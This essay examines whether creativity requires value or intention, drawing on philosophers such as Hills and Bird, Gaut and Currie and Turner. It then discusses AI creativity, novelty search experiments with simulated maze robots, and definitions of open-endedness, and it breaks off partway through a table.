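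Avraamov's sirens are a better example for Hills and Bird, because he had no obvious problem to solve. A listener can find the symphony original and imaginative without deciding whether it is any good. The listener has to know that Avraamov meant the sirens as music, but knowing what kind of thing something is doesn't rank it. Judging some ideas more imaginative than others does rank them, and so uses a criterion in the broadest sense, but it need not mean ranking them by how well they succeed.

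### One imagination, good ideas and bad

The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus and infrared radiation. He also believed that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun had a cool, inhabited surface. Hills and Bird find it implausible that his creativity produced the discoveries while some other trait produced the mistakes. They also reject the view that a single trait produced both but should be called "creative" only when it leads to something valuable, because "a creative bad idea" doesn't sound like a contradiction.

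Their argument works against anyone who thinks that all of a creative person's ideas are good, but the standard definition doesn't require this. An archer uses the same skill when she misses as when she hits, and we can still define that skill as a tendency to hit. Herschel's idea of an inhabited Sun could be a miss in the same sense. Pearson makes the related point that people call a musician creative because of the songs, so it would be a mistake to conclude that every song by a creative musician must be creative. The comparison with archery fails for someone whose ideas are never any good. Hills and Bird think this person could still be creative, but nobody would call an archer skilled if she never hit anything.

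Hills and Bird define creativity as a trait that requires imagination instead of value. A creative person has many ideas (fertility), the ideas are new (originality) and come from using the imagination, and the person is motivated to carry them through. Hills and Bird accept that this trait often produces rubbish. They think valuable work also requires good models to learn from and the judgement to pick out the better ideas, and they argue in *Against creativity* that being more creative often gets in the way of producing anything valuable.

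This definition doesn't clearly exclude every criterion. Sánchez-Dorado reports that Hills and Bird think imagination contributes to creativity partly by combining ideas from different traditions and partly by finding ways to meet several constraints at once. For example, a poet may need words that suit both the poem's form and an emotion. Each of those constraints is a criterion, and carrying an idea through to completion also requires some notion of what would complete it. So Hills and Bird don't require the result to be good, but the creative person they describe still spends much of the time trying to meet standards.

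Brainard objects to defining creativity as a trait. She imagines Ted, a teenager who only watches short videos. One day he thinks of an original joke, makes props and films his own video, then goes back to watching. Ted has done something creative without being a creative person. She concludes that creativity belongs primarily to processes, and that people and products are creative because of the processes they are involved in.

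In *The value of creativity*, the philosopher Julia Langkau proposes separate standards for creative products and creative processes. Products must be new and valuable, but a process can be creative even if it leads to nothing valuable or to no product at all. In *Theories of Creativity*, she compares creativity to empathy, which often leads people to help others, though a theory of empathy doesn't have to be a theory of helping. Her proposal would settle much of the argument about Herschel, whose thinking could be creative even where his conclusions were not. It also fits the example of the failed rack, because Hills and Bird claim that the torturer exercised creativity, which is a claim about the process.

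Langkau argues that there are two concepts of creativity, citing a study in which East Asian participants put more emphasis on external aspects, such as visible products, and North American participants put more on inner experience. But people can share a concept and still care about different parts of it. Langkau also thinks the creative process is very likely valuable in itself, which would explain why parents treasure their children's bad drawings. That is plausible for drawing and knitting but not for designing instruments of torture. Hills and Bird point out that a torturer may find the work satisfying even if it isn't good for him.

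### Original nonsense

The most common argument that a creative thing must be valuable is that Kant's "original nonsense" is new but not creative. Hills and Bird reply that this shows only that originality is not enough for creativity, and that the further requirement could be something other than value.

They also doubt that Kant was making this argument. He was discussing how people produce beautiful art. He thought they couldn't do it by following rules or by copying, and he called the talent they need genius. He required works of genius to be exemplary, so that other people can use them as a standard, and this seems to make value part of genius. But a few pages later he writes that taste disciplines genius by "clipping its wings", and that if one of them has to give way, it should be genius. That would be an odd thing to write if genius already guaranteed good work. Hills and Bird conclude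 that Kant's genius can produce all sorts of original things, including nonsense, and that the results are beautiful art only when taste has made them exemplary.

The passages are also consistent if genius already includes taste and taste restrains only what Kant calls spirit, the animating power of the mind. Hills and Bird reject this reading because Kant writes that taste restrains genius and refers to the combination of taste with genius in the section's title. Their own reading also has a problem, because the remark about nonsense comes in a list of what genius is, where "its products must at the same time be models" looks like a claim about genius rather than about beautiful art.

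Whatever Kant meant, Hills and Bird think any argument from nonsense faces a dilemma. If the nonsense has no content, like a random string of letters, then it can't have come from the imagination, because imagining always represents something. The lack of imagination would then explain why it isn't creative, with no need to mention value. If the nonsense does have some content, it may well be creative, though only slightly, like most new sentences people make up.

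Hills and Bird deal too quickly with nonsense that has no content. Much instrumental music has no obvious content either, and most people think composing it is creative. Hills and Bird could say that the composer imagined the sounds, so the content was in the composer's mind. But someone could also imagine a random string of letters before writing it down. Hills and Bird would then have to call the string slightly creative or find some other reason to exclude it.

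Pearson offers another explanation. He thinks that when people hear incoherent rambling, they accept that nobody has said exactly those words before, but they easily classify it as gibberish, just as they would classify a new fingerprint as a fingerprint. Something is original in his stronger sense only if it doesn't fit the categories people already have. This condition excludes most nonsense without mentioning its value, but it doesn't seem to exclude the first piece of gibberish anyone ever heard.

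### Praise built into the word

Sánchez-Dorado defends the value condition by looking at what people do when they call something creative. She thinks creativity is a thick concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. For example, someone who calls Maria "dogmatic" is saying that she holds strong beliefs and criticising her for it. Someone who didn't mean to criticise her would choose another word, such as "assertive".

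She also thinks that the description and the evaluation are inseparable. The invented word "gred", which she borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, applies to anything both good and red. A warm red mitten is gred, but its colour has nothing to do with its warmth. In a creative thing, according to Sánchez-Dorado, the novelty is part of what is good about it. This improves on the standard definition, because a reliable clock with a uniquely shaped scratch on the back is both new and effective, but the scratch doesn't make it creative.

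The value doesn't have to be large. Sánchez-Dorado writes that creative things are "valuable-in-a-way", depending on the aims and standards of a community. Gaut likewise holds that they are valuable only under certain conditions. In science, Sánchez-Dorado thinks, a creative model at least shows a tradition and its possibilities more clearly. Her example is the MONIAC, a 1949 machine that represented an economy with water flowing through tanks and pipes. Few economists built hydraulic models afterwards, but the machine made some of their assumptions visible and let them try out policies by turning valves.

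Crimes are again the difficult cases. Jean-Baptiste Carrier, an official of the French Revolution, bound prisoners together in pairs and drowned them in the Loire. Sánchez-Dorado thinks that if we call this creative, we concede that its novelty has some merit, perhaps because it helps us understand patterns in such crimes. She cites our unease as evidence, since we tend to say that we have to "admit" a crime was creative. A simpler explanation is that people mostly use the word for things they like, so it sounds like praise even when they don't intend any. Almost anything new also has the merit she describes, because it reveals something about what came before it. Gibberish, for example, shows by contrast what ordinary sentences are like. She excludes nonsense because it has no relevant value for knowledge, but to do this consistently she needs a standard that nonsense fails and Carrier's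 drownings meet.

For Pearson, the value lies in the experience of the person who calls something creative. He argues that real originality produces a surprise close to wonder, and that this feeling is valuable in itself even when horror outweighs it. His examples include the composer Karlheinz Stockhausen, who described the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a great work of art and later apologised, and the novelist Ian McEwan, who recalled following the news in "sickened wonderment". These reactions show that people can feel something like awe at an atrocity, but not that this feeling is why they call it creative, since they might also feel it about an earthquake. Pearson therefore adds that the observer must have good reason to believe someone acted on purpose.

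Brainard holds that creativity always has value because it is a kind of successful exploration, in which the explorer learns something. In 1933 the inventor Nikola Tesla proposed a camera for photographing thoughts, which he believed formed images on the retina. Hills and Bird call the idea worthless. Brainard replies that Tesla learned what would be possible if his assumptions were true. In the same way, a creative killer learns more about killing, and a detective who anticipates the killer's moves gains the same understanding for a better purpose.

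Both proposals keep the value condition by making value follow from novelty. Pearson accepts that once originality is strong enough to cause the right kind of surprise, a separate value condition seems superfluous. Brainard's explorers can fail, but her example of failure is a comedian who writes down a joke and then realises she has heard it before, which is a failure of novelty. A new joke that made nobody laugh could still have taught the comedian something. Hills and Bird could accept most of this, because they object to requiring a good product, and neither Pearson nor Brainard requires one in the ordinary sense.

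### Work that finds its judges late

It can take a long time to find out whether something is valuable. Sánchez-Dorado notes that scientists can judge how fruitful an idea was only in retrospect. Langkau's survey of the psychology of creativity cites James Kaufman and Ronald Beghetto, who describe the highest level of creativity as "a typically posthumous distinction". Anyone who holds that a creative thing must be valuable has to decide whether something recognised as valuable only later was already creative while everyone dismissed it.

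The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi held that a new idea is creative in the full sense only if a field of experts accepts it into a domain, such as painting or genetics. He was willing to say that Raphael was creative in the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries but not in between, because critics' opinion of the paintings fell and rose again. He allowed that someone whose work the field ignores may still be brilliant or personally creative.

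His theory describes reputations well and explains why expert juries have so much influence over what people call creative. But it makes the experts' reasoning hard to understand. When critics disagree about whether a painting is creative, they point to features of the painting. If their acceptance makes the painting creative, they have nothing to be right or wrong about before they decide.

A work can be recognised late even when the criterion for judging it has hardly changed. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900. Throughout that time, a theory of inheritance had to account for how traits pass from parents to offspring. Mendel's ratios met that criterion, and a reader in 1866 could have checked them by growing peas, so we would naturally say that his work was already creative and biologists had failed to notice.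 Raphael's reputation, by contrast, changed partly because critics changed their minds about what makes a painting good, so there may be no fixed standard that his paintings met throughout.

This difference matters for defending neglected work. If someone says that Avraamov's symphony is creative because listeners will one day admire it, present indifference cannot refute the claim, because a later audience might always admire it. The claim becomes testable only if its defender also says what those listeners will hear in the sirens, for example a way of organising noise that other composers could use.

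## Whether the maker must have had a goal

Listeners can judge Avraamov's sirens by a standard that never occurred to him. So even if every judgement of creativity uses a criterion, the criterion could be the judge's alone, and the maker might have had no goal. Many philosophers reject this possibility because they accept the intentional agency condition, which says that nothing counts as creative unless its maker was deliberately pursuing a goal. If they are right, anyone who calls a thing creative must also believe something about what its maker was trying to do.

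Philosophers disagree about how much creativity requires of the maker. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, require at least that the work result non-accidentally from someone's agency. Gaut requires what he calls flair, which means that makers act with a purpose, understand their field, judge when its rules apply, and evaluate the work well enough to know when to stop.

### Accidents and praise

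In Gaut's main example, someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original painting. Gaut says this person has not been creative, because the painting was pure luck. Brainard makes a similar point about a canvas covered in splashes and swirls. People might call it creative if Jackson Pollock had painted it, but probably not if it was a drop cloth that a muralist had left on the floor.

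Most people would agree with both verdicts, but the examples don't show that creativity requires intention. The spill had no purpose, but it also came from a process that hardly ever produces good paintings. If the same person knocked over the paints again, the result would almost certainly be a mess. Either the lack of purpose or the unreliable process could explain why nobody was creative.

Goals and luck can also occur together. Charles Goodyear tried to make rubber more useful by mixing it with one available material after another. Gaut denies that this was creative, because such a mechanical search shows no skill or understanding. Helliwell, in *Can AI create with flair*, doubts that the example fits, since on one account Goodyear made his discovery when he accidentally dropped a mixture onto a hot surface. Either way he had a goal, so a goal is not enough for creativity. If he was creative,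 it was probably because he saw what the accident was good for.

Paul and Stokes rely more on the argument that calling something creative praises it, and that only someone responsible for a thing can deserve praise for it. This would explain why "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, and why something is wrong with saying that *Guernica* is creative but no one is responsible for it. They also say that someone challenged for calling *White Light* creative will probably talk about how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he wanted the painting to express.

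The sentence about *Guernica* may sound wrong only because everyone knows that paintings have painters. People also praise things without praising anybody, as when they call a view magnificent. In a thought experiment that doesn't depend on how people talk, Paul and Stokes imagine a world whose inhabitants produce art and useful tools by instinct, as easily as we breathe, and conclude that nobody there is creative. But anyone who would call a termite mound creative will disagree, so the thought experiment mostly restates the dispute.

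### Horns, burrs and Boden's three kinds

Evolution is a better test than the spill, because it has no intentions but does reliably produce things that work. Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, use it to attack the intentional agency condition. Their main example is the ceratopsids, the group of dinosaurs that includes *Triceratops*, which evolved a great variety of horns and frills from a single basic plan. They set out the argument they oppose as follows:

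1. Things that come out of a creative process are valuable in a special way.
2. A process is creative only if there is an intention behind it.
3. Evolution has no intentions.
4. So evolution is not creative (from 2 and 3).
5. So the products of evolution may be valuable, but not in this special way (from 1 and 4).

Someone who believes that God works through evolution could reject the third premise. Currie and Turner accept it and reject the second. They start from Boden's theory that there are three kinds of creativity and argue that evolution has a version of each. For comparison, they use Velcro, which the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral began developing in 1941 after noticing how burrs clung to his trousers and dog.

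| Kind of creativity | Velcro | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial: joining familiar things | The idea of a burr, carried out in manufactured materials | Sexual reproduction mixes two parents' genes; a horse and a donkey produce a mule |
| Exploratory: searching a space of possibilities | De Mestral tries nylon because cotton wears out quickly | Mutation and selection lead a population to better-adapted forms |
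| Transformational: changing the space itself | Designers of clothing have new ways to fasten it | Bodies with many cells can grow larger and give different cells different tasks |

An existing species in a new place can also be a fruitful combination. Cane toads at the front of their spread across Australia are more active and feed faster than those in areas invaded earlier. Transformations on the scale of many-celled life are rare, but Currie and Turner reply that comparable human inventions, such as agriculture and printing, are rare too. If Velcro counts as a big enough change, so does the way earthworms alter soil, which allows different organisms to live there.

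The parallels are close, but they mainly describe where new things come from. A machine that shuffled genes at random would also combine familiar things and wander through a space of possibilities. Unlike the machine, evolution involves selection and heredity. Variants that suit their surroundings tend to leave more offspring, and the offspring resemble them, so small improvements can accumulate. Nothing similar happens to the spilled paint, so adaptations are not accidental in the way the spill is, even though the mutations behind them may be.

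Currie and Turner therefore propose an evolutionary kind of flair. A process has it if it works in Boden's three ways, responds to its context, is spontaneous, and makes people want to find out how it happened. They drop Gaut's requirements of understanding and purpose. In support, they cite Gaut's own view that people often use imagination to be creative but that creativity doesn't depend on it, and they think the same is true of purpose.

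The comparison shows that their view is coherent, though Gaut can accept it for imagination and reject it for purpose. They mainly argue that we lose very little if we stop requiring purpose for creativity. People can still find the products of evolution surprising and beautiful and ask how they arose, even though evolution can't deserve an award. They admit that someone could instead recognise two concepts, intentional and non-intentional creativity, and that the choice is partly a matter of taste. Even then, non-intentional creativity wouldn't require the maker to have a goal.

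### Fitness or the viewer's response

Fitness is one criterion that applies even without intention. It ranks variants by how well they tend to survive and reproduce in their surroundings. It is external because a variant can fail to meet it, for example by being too conspicuous to escape predators. It would stop being external if "fit" meant only "survived", because every survivor would be fit by definition.

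Fitness can even depend on taste. The male kakapo, a New Zealand parrot, digs a bowl in the ground and spends the night booming from it to attract a female. This doesn't help him survive, but females choose their mates, so their preferences are part of the environment he is adapted to.

But people rarely use fitness as their criterion when they call evolution creative. Biologists still debate whether ceratopsid horns and frills were mainly for protection or display, and museum visitors admire them without knowing which. Currie and Turner's second proposal, the product-first account, starts from this admiration. On this account, a process is creative if its products are worth engaging with aesthetically and if learning about the process deepens that engagement. They interpret "aesthetic" broadly, so appreciating how well Velcro works can count.

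An obvious worry is that almost anything could be worth engaging with. They consider a mud puddle and a beautiful valley in a volcanic crater in New Mexico, which would make the geology behind the valley creative. They reply that people do not collect and display mud puddles as they do dinosaur skulls. But this makes creativity depend on what museums happen to value, and it is hard to believe that digging up another skull makes evolution more creative. They also offer the reply that geological processes are creative too. Finally, they suggest counting only the kind of engagement that leads people to wonder how the object arose and to look for something like evolutionary flair.

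The last suggestion is the most promising, because an object can fail to reward that kind of curiosity. But it conflicts with their view that a random process, such as spilling paint, is creative if it produces a brilliant abstract painting, even though nobody deserves praise for it. Learning that the painting came from someone bumping into a table would probably end a viewer's curiosity rather than deepen it, so the spill doesn't seem to be creative by their own fuller definition.

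Both proposals remove the maker's goal but keep a criterion. In the first, selection favours some variants over others whether or not anyone observes it. In the second, viewers need a standard for deciding what is worth their attention, and that standard is useful only if some objects fail to meet it.

### Songs nobody planned

Human artists may also be less intentional than the condition suggests. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the songwriter Neil Young, who says he stops writing as soon as he starts thinking and resumes only when an idea comes "out of nowhere". Paul Simon says he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. Kauppinen (2021), in *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit*, argues that a creative achievement can deserve praise even if it is effortless and beyond the artist's control.

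Paul and Stokes can accept much of this. Young doesn't plan the idea, but he sits down to write songs and decides when to stop. They consider Pollock's paintings the result of his agency, even though he said he painted in a kind of trance. So the songwriters are good evidence against requiring makers to know in advance what they are going to make, but weaker evidence against requiring only a general aim, such as writing a good song.

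More importantly, Langland-Hassan argues that a work can be unintended without being a fluke. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise. In his view, Young's genes and experiences have tuned him in a similar way, so he can produce good songs without intending them. He says the same of the neural networks behind generative AI. A network's connections start with random strengths, which the training procedure repeatedly adjusts according to how well the network performs. For instance, one network may generate pictures of goats while another classifies pictures as generated or real, and the procedure adjusts the first whenever the second correctly identifies a generated picture.

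Tuning explains why the spilled paint differs from a song, but it still requires a criterion. Every guitar's strings have some tension, but people call a guitar tuned only if its strings match a standard. The goat network's standard is to produce pictures that the other network can't distinguish from photographs. This standard can shape the network's pictures without the network wanting anything.

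An opponent can reply that the standard came from people. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, argue that real creativity expresses agency, which they doubt these programs have. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, say that creative programs generally can't explain why they are being creative without ultimately referring to their designers' values and goals. The required goal might therefore belong to the programmers and whoever writes the prompt.

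Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, object that none of these people can foresee what the system will produce. This is true, but Young couldn't foresee his songs either. If a general aim is enough for him, it may be enough for programmers who wanted a system that writes good poems. However, a general aim explains little about the particular result. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, wanted it to win. That goal doesn't explain why it chose strategies that were unfamiliar even to experts, and the designers don't deserve credit for each surprising move, just as a chess teacher doesn't deserve credit for every game a pupil wins.

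### What the phrase "creative AI" can show

Pearson and colleagues want to abandon the intentional agency condition, although Pearson's earlier work on malevolent creativity required observers to have good reason to believe that someone had acted on purpose. They argue that philosophers defended the condition mainly by appealing to how people talk, and that people now talk differently. As part of their evidence, they compared how often "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appear in Google's collection of digitised books and in a large collection of online news. "Creative AI" rose sharply in the books from about 2017 and also became more common in the news.

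They call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because some of these sentences may deny that AI is creative or merely report the debate, and people who do call it creative may not have thought much about it. Both sets of data stop in 2022, so they include almost nothing written after ChatGPT's release that November. "Creative AI" can also mean software for creative work, just as "creative department" means the people who design the advertisements, and the phrase would become more common if people wrote more about AI.

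Even a clear change in usage wouldn't show that people have stopped caring about intentions, because they might be attributing intentions to the software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a survey in which people who attributed more agency to a system also tended to consider it more creative, though most participants called the systems "tools". As Pearson and colleagues point out, this correlation doesn't show that people judge agency first. Their better evidence is that philosophers such as Langland-Hassan call AI creative without assuming that it has intentions. These philosophers may be wrong that AI is creative, but they don't seem to be misusing the word "creative".

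### From tuning to ability

Pearson and colleagues think tuning is a good start but not enough. A single work that expresses a system's tuning could still look like a fluke to an observer, and a well-tuned system could produce the same thing forever. They propose that people who call a maker creative are inferring an ability. The maker must be organised so that it could produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random.

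Repeated success is the most obvious evidence of this ability. The outputs should also vary in ways that seem neither mechanical nor random. It helps to know that somebody designed the system to produce such things, or to see it change course when it meets an obstacle. Stated intentions are evidence too, because someone who announces a plan and then carries it out probably didn't succeed by luck. Explanations given afterwards also count as evidence, though they can be wrong. When Langland-Hassan asked the language model GPT-4 in late 2023 to explain a poem it had just written, it described alternating rhymes, but the poem was in couplets.

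Because none of this evidence is essential, Pearson and colleagues can explain why intentions seem so important without requiring them. They can also treat *Wuthering Heights* as creative, though it was Emily Brontë's only novel. She planned the book and solved many smaller problems while writing it, so it is reasonable to think she could have written another.

Their account relies on goals more than it first appears to. They say that the ability must work in a "goal-directed (i.e., non-random)" way, but a process can be non-random without having a goal. Water runs downhill very regularly, and few people would say it has a goal. If being non-random is enough, evolution has the ability, as they want it to. If the system must contain a goal, evolution probably doesn't have the ability, and they need to explain what such a goal is. Some philosophers would answer with Daniel Dennett's intentional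 stance, which treats a system as having goals when this helps to predict what it does.

### One masterpiece, then a hundred

Suppose a visitor finds a sealed box that prints a melody whenever someone presses a button, and the first melody is a masterpiece. One in a million random melodies is a masterpiece, and a box with real ability would print one every time. The visitor starts out thinking that random printing is a billion times as likely as real ability. The first masterpiece multiplies the odds of ability by a million, which still leaves them at 1,000 to 1 against. A second would make them 1,000 to 1 in favour, and after a hundred there would be no reasonable doubt.

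The visitor learns more about the box from the later melodies, but they don't change how it made the first one. Pearson and colleagues write that nobody would call a machine creative if it produced one painting and then broke down. They may be right about what people would say, but on their own account the machine may have had the ability all along and broken before it could provide the evidence.

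The calculation also assumes that the visitor hears every melody, not just the ones the box's owner chose to keep. Even then, a run of a hundred rules out only luck. The box might contain a hundred unpublished melodies by a forgotten composer, in which case the creativity was the composer's. To test this, the visitor could ask for the last melody again as a funeral march for two bassoons. A box that only played back stored melodies would be unlikely to have that version. Computer scientists have disagreed about whether assessing a program's creativity requires knowing how it works. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposed criteria based on a program's measurable behaviour, and thought observers could ignore its inner workings. Simon Colton, who had built a mathematical discovery system and an automated painter, argued that the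 way a program produces its work matters too. The example of the forgotten composer supports Colton, although the visitor can learn something about the process without opening the box, by asking for the bassoon version.

Pearson and colleagues say that people would call a black box creative "simply on the grounds of its consistency" if it kept producing masterpieces. But consistency isn't enough, because a box that printed a hundred dull melodies would be just as consistent. Someone has to judge each melody a masterpiece before counting it, and a person with different tastes might count fewer. Many of Ritchie's criteria also depend on ratings of how good each output is, and he deliberately left open where those ratings should come from.

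The visitor doesn't need a finished criterion before listening. Suppose the first ten melodies sound strange, but the visitor gradually notices that each one introduces a wrong note and later makes it sound right. Those ten melodies are little evidence that the box can meet this standard reliably, because the visitor derived the standard from them. But the next ninety could fail to meet it. If they meet it in ninety different ways, the visitor has good evidence that the box can do something difficult, without knowing whether anyone intended it to.

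## Searching for novelty instead of an objective

The visitor needs a standard to call the melodies masterpieces, but the box might have produced them without one. Some computer programs work almost without a standard. They reward a result for being different from earlier results, never for being closer to a solution, yet they have solved problems that programs aimed directly at the solution failed to solve.

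Most search programs rely on an objective function, a formula that scores each candidate by how near it is to the goal. In evolutionary computation, the program copies the highest-scoring candidates with small random changes, scores the copies, and repeats this for many generations. The method fails on deceptive problems, where candidates have to score worse before they can score better. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers outward. To escape, they must first push their fingers together, and an objective function that measured how far apart the fingers were would penalise that move.

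In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed a method called novelty search, which ignores the objective altogether. Nobody can list in advance all the stepping stones that lead to an ambitious goal, so the program builds on anything that is really different from what came before.

### How the program measures novelty

Novelty search works as follows:

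1. The experimenter chooses a behaviour description, a set of measurements that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this could be the place where the robot stops.
2. The program tries out every candidate in the current population and records its behaviour.
3. It compares each behaviour with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
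4. It finds the *k* most similar behaviours and averages their distances from the new one. This average is the candidate's novelty score.
5. It adds the candidate to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
6. It copies the highest-scoring candidates with random changes and returns to step 2.

Suppose *k* is 3. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2. If a robot stops in an unvisited corridor and its nearest neighbours are 20, 25 and 30 units away, it scores 25, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. Once several robots have stopped in that corridor, another robot that stops there scores almost nothing.

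Lehman and Stanley use the example of a two-legged robot to explain why searching for novelty might lead to something useful. At first, the robot can earn a reward by falling over in a new way. But there are only so many ways to fall, and once the program has found most of them, a robot has to stay upright for a while, and eventually walk, to do something new.

### Thirty-nine runs out of forty

Their main experiment used simulated robots in two mazes, with a small neural network controlling each robot. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles, and four showed the rough direction of the goal. The network's two outputs turned the robot and drove it forward. The harder maze had dead ends that came close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

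Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary program with three rewards. One version rewarded robots for stopping near the goal, another rewarded them for stopping where no robot had stopped before, and the third gave scores at random. A run succeeded if a robot stopped within five units of the goal.

| Reward | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
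| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding robots at random, because the robots gathered in the dead ends. Even in the medium maze, rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials as novelty search (an average of 56,334, against 18,274). Lehman and Stanley also evolved two-legged walkers. Across 50 runs, those evolved with novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres, and those evolved with an objective walked 2.88.

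They warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, and one of their tests shows why. When they removed two of the hard maze's walls, robots could earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the objective version in 2. Much of novelty search's earlier success had depended on the walls, which limited how many ways there were to be different.

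Later researchers confirmed and clarified the original result. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis repeated the hard maze experiment in 2016 in *Surprise Search*, and novelty search solved the maze in 48 of 50 runs. Lehman and Stanley report another replication, in which novelty alone reached solutions fastest but combining it with closeness to the goal made the solutions more exact. A theoretical analysis, *Novelty search*, concludes that the method behaves like a uniform random search in the long run.

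Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) describe novelty search as sampling evenly from the space of behaviours, which explores more than picking networks at random. Suppose 99 in every 100 random networks drive their robot straight into the first wall. Someone who picked networks at random would see that same result again and again, while someone who could sample stopping places evenly would soon reach every corner of the maze. Doncieux and colleagues also suspect that novelty search keeps favouring candidates whose descendants can vary widely, even after it has reached every part of the behaviour space.

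### What the experimenter still decides

Novelty search spreads its effort over behaviours, so whoever defines "behaviour" decides where the effort goes. Lehman and Stanley defined it as the place where the robot stopped, because the task was to get somewhere. If they had counted left turns instead, the program could have produced robots with every possible count without any of them leaving the first corridor. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point out that choosing a definition requires knowing which features of behaviour affect success. It doesn't require knowing how they affect it, so novelty search needs less guidance than a carefully shaped objective.

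The description of a robot's behaviour can be quite crude. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, and the program still solved the maze consistently with only four squares. It also coped with a far more detailed description, which recorded each robot's position 200 times during a trial. It did much worse when they described robots only by their distance from the goal, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. This description treats robots in quite different parts of the maze as alike, so a robot that reaches a useful stepping stone may not count as new if others have already reached a dead end equally far from the goal. Rewarding robots for an unusual distance still worked better than rewarding them for a short one, which solved the maze in only 3 runs.

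Kistemaker and Whiteson explain these results by a candidate's potential, which is how likely its descendants are to reach each level of success. They argue that a good description treats candidates with equal potential as the same. But they add that anyone who could calculate this potential would already know how successful every candidate was and would not need to search. In practice experimenters have to guess, and in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) find that the archive partly corrects the biases a poor guess introduces.

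Experimenters can also impose a minimum condition, which is a criterion that candidates either pass or fail. In one variant of novelty search, a candidate that fails to reach a basic level of performance gets a novelty score of zero. In the maze with missing walls, for example, the rule could be that a robot must stay inside. Lehman and Stanley suggest viewing natural evolution partly in this way, as a process that finds many different ways of living, all of which must allow the organism to reproduce.

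The program still uses the goal to end the run. It checks whether each robot has reached the goal, because the novelty scores can't show which robot solved the maze. Without this check, the search would continue past the solution and produce more and more robots that stopped in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find these robots underwhelming, however complex they became.

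So keeping a result to build on is different from judging it a success. In another test, Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest whenever it was full. The program solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, even though it chose what to keep by novelty and age, never by closeness to the goal. This is good evidence that the intermediate steps of a search don't have to meet the standard for the final result. But the final robot counted as a solution only because somebody wanted it to reach a particular place.

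The novelty score is also a criterion in the broad sense, because it ranks robots and a robot can score badly. But it isn't a fixed target. The same robot can score well in one generation and badly in the next, and the program doesn't reward any one stopping place throughout.

### Beating a prediction, and keeping the best of each kind

Surprise search rewards candidates for differing from what a simple model predicts, whether or not they are new. Yannakakis and Liapis, in *Searching for Surprise*, illustrate the difference between novelty and surprise with a card game in which players guess the next card. If every card so far has been different, another new card is novel but expected, while a repeat of the first card is surprising even though players have seen it before.

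In the maze, the program groups robots by where they stop and predicts where each group will stop next by extending its movement between the last two generations. It then rewards robots for stopping far from the predicted places. In effect, it rewards ideas for being unexpected, regardless of how good they are, so it covers only half of Yudkowsky's definition of creative surprise. The program solved the hard maze in 49 of 50 runs, one more than novelty search.

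The goal isn't part of the reward, but it indirectly affects the search through the settings. Gravina and colleagues tried many numbers of groups and chose the one that solved the maze most often. Their results show that the method can work without an objective in the reward, but not that someone without a goal would have found those settings. Yannakakis and Liapis also suggest adding an explicit minimum level of value, so that the program looks for surprises only among acceptable results.

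Quality-diversity methods go further and keep the best candidate of each kind, such as the fastest robot for each style of walking. They need two standards, one for telling kinds apart and another for comparing candidates of the same kind. A program called POET applies such a method to training environments. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how it pairs each simulated agent with its own gradually changing terrain and sometimes moves agents from one terrain to another. Agents eventually master terrains that they could not learn to solve by training on them directly. Nobody chose the final terrains in advance, but the program still needs a measure of how well an agent does on each one.

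### An observer who stops learning

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things, as evolution and human technology seem to do. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to define this without saying what is interesting. They imagine an observer who sees a sequence of artefacts of any kind, such as aircraft designs or scientific papers, and tries to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the observer's prediction of artefact *T* is after seeing the artefacts up to time *t*, and E is the average over chance.

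The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ such that

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In other words, if the observer stops learning at time *t*, there will always be something further ahead that is even harder to predict.

The system is learnable if, for every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

This means that an observer predicts the same artefact better after seeing more of the sequence. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions.

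Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading the papers that a laboratory publishes. With invented figures, the student's average loss might look like this:

| Papers the student has read | Loss on paper 10 | Loss on paper 20 | Loss on paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| First 15 | – | 3 | 6 |
| First 25 | – | – | 4 |

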